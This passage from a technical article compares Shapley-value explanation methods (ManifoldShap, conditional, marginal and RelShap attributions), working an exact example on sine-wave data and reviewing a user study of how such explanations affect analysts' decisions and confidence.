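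The second experiment reduces the size of Z on data where feature 1 has a standard deviation of 2 and feature 2 is the sine of feature 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Taufiq and colleagues report that ManifoldShap's attributions for feature 2 spread out as Z shrinks to 90% and 85% of the data but remain closer to zero than conditional Shapley attributions. At 80%, ManifoldShap's attributions are no longer concentrated around zero.

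An exact calculation for one input, (1.2, 0.9), is less favourable:

| Distribution of the missing features | v({2}) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Restricted to the 90% region | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Restricted to the 80% region | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.74 |

If feature 2 is 0.9, feature 1 is usually near 1.5 but is sometimes near −4.5, where the wave has the same height. The conditional average includes both groups of values, but the restricted average leaves out nearly all of those near −4.5 because they are rare enough to fall outside Z. For this input, ManifoldShap gives most of the credit to the null feature even with the 90% region, while conditional attributions rank the two features correctly.

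This is only one input, and the experiment estimated the conditional values with a surrogate, so the reported comparison may be right for other points. But the example shows that ManifoldShap attributions can be further from the interventional ones than the conditional attributions are, so ManifoldShap isn't always a compromise between the two. Practitioners would rarely choose a region as small as 80%, although a badly calibrated test for realistic inputs could have the same effect.

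### Later comparisons

No one appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments. The original paper also didn't test trained models whose errors on inputs outside the data arose naturally, as they did in the random forests that Hooker and Mentch studied. We therefore don't know how often ManifoldShap would change the explanation of an ordinary model, or by how much.

In the closest later comparison, Lee and colleagues report that RelShap, their method based on exact database rules, found the dominant feature in controlled settings where ManifoldShap, conditional attributions and KernelSHAP did not. They designed these settings around relations such as age determining life stage, which exact rules can enforce perfectly and an estimated region can only approximate. The result is good evidence that a learned Z can miss hard constraints, but weaker evidence about data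 where the features are correlated and no rule connects them.

The two papers also use different standards for a correct attribution, and each method does well partly because its inventors chose the standard. Lee and colleagues want attributions to reflect the process that generated the data. In their loan example, with an exact calculation and a boosted-tree model, KernelSHAP gave life stage an attribution of 0.23 and ranked it first. RelShap gave it zero and ranked age first, because life stage adds nothing once age is known. If a model used life stage and ignored age, the interventional standard in the 2023 paper would give age zero. RelShap would give age half of the credit, because fixing either feature determines the model's output.

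*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports a larger comparison of marginal and conditional attributions on trained models. It tested eight ways of filling in missing features, using logistic regression and boosted trees on five data sets about financial, medical and other risks. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases with and without explanations. To keep computing methods from affecting the comparison, the researchers trained networks to predict each kind of attribution directly.

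| Measure | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct decision, relative to no explanation | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Odds of higher confidence, relative to no explanation | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Odds of rating the explanation clear, relative to the average | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Network agreed with a long KernelSHAP run on the top feature | 80% | 63% |

Neither choice had a statistically reliable effect on accuracy, but conditional attributions made participants considerably more confident. This calls for caution, because confidence without better decisions can lead people to rely too heavily on a model. Conditional attributions were also harder for a network to learn (last row), which is consistent with the surrogate's poor results with hundreds of features.

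*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* left out manifold-restricted attributions on the grounds that they need generative models or assumptions that are often incompatible with fast production systems. That reason is weaker for ManifoldShap with marginal draws, which needs only data rows and a test for realistic inputs. The redraw loop could still be too slow for every transaction, but a network trained on ManifoldShap attributions would need the loop only during training. The same study design could therefore include ManifoldShap to test whether removing unrealistic inputs makes any difference to people reading the explanations.
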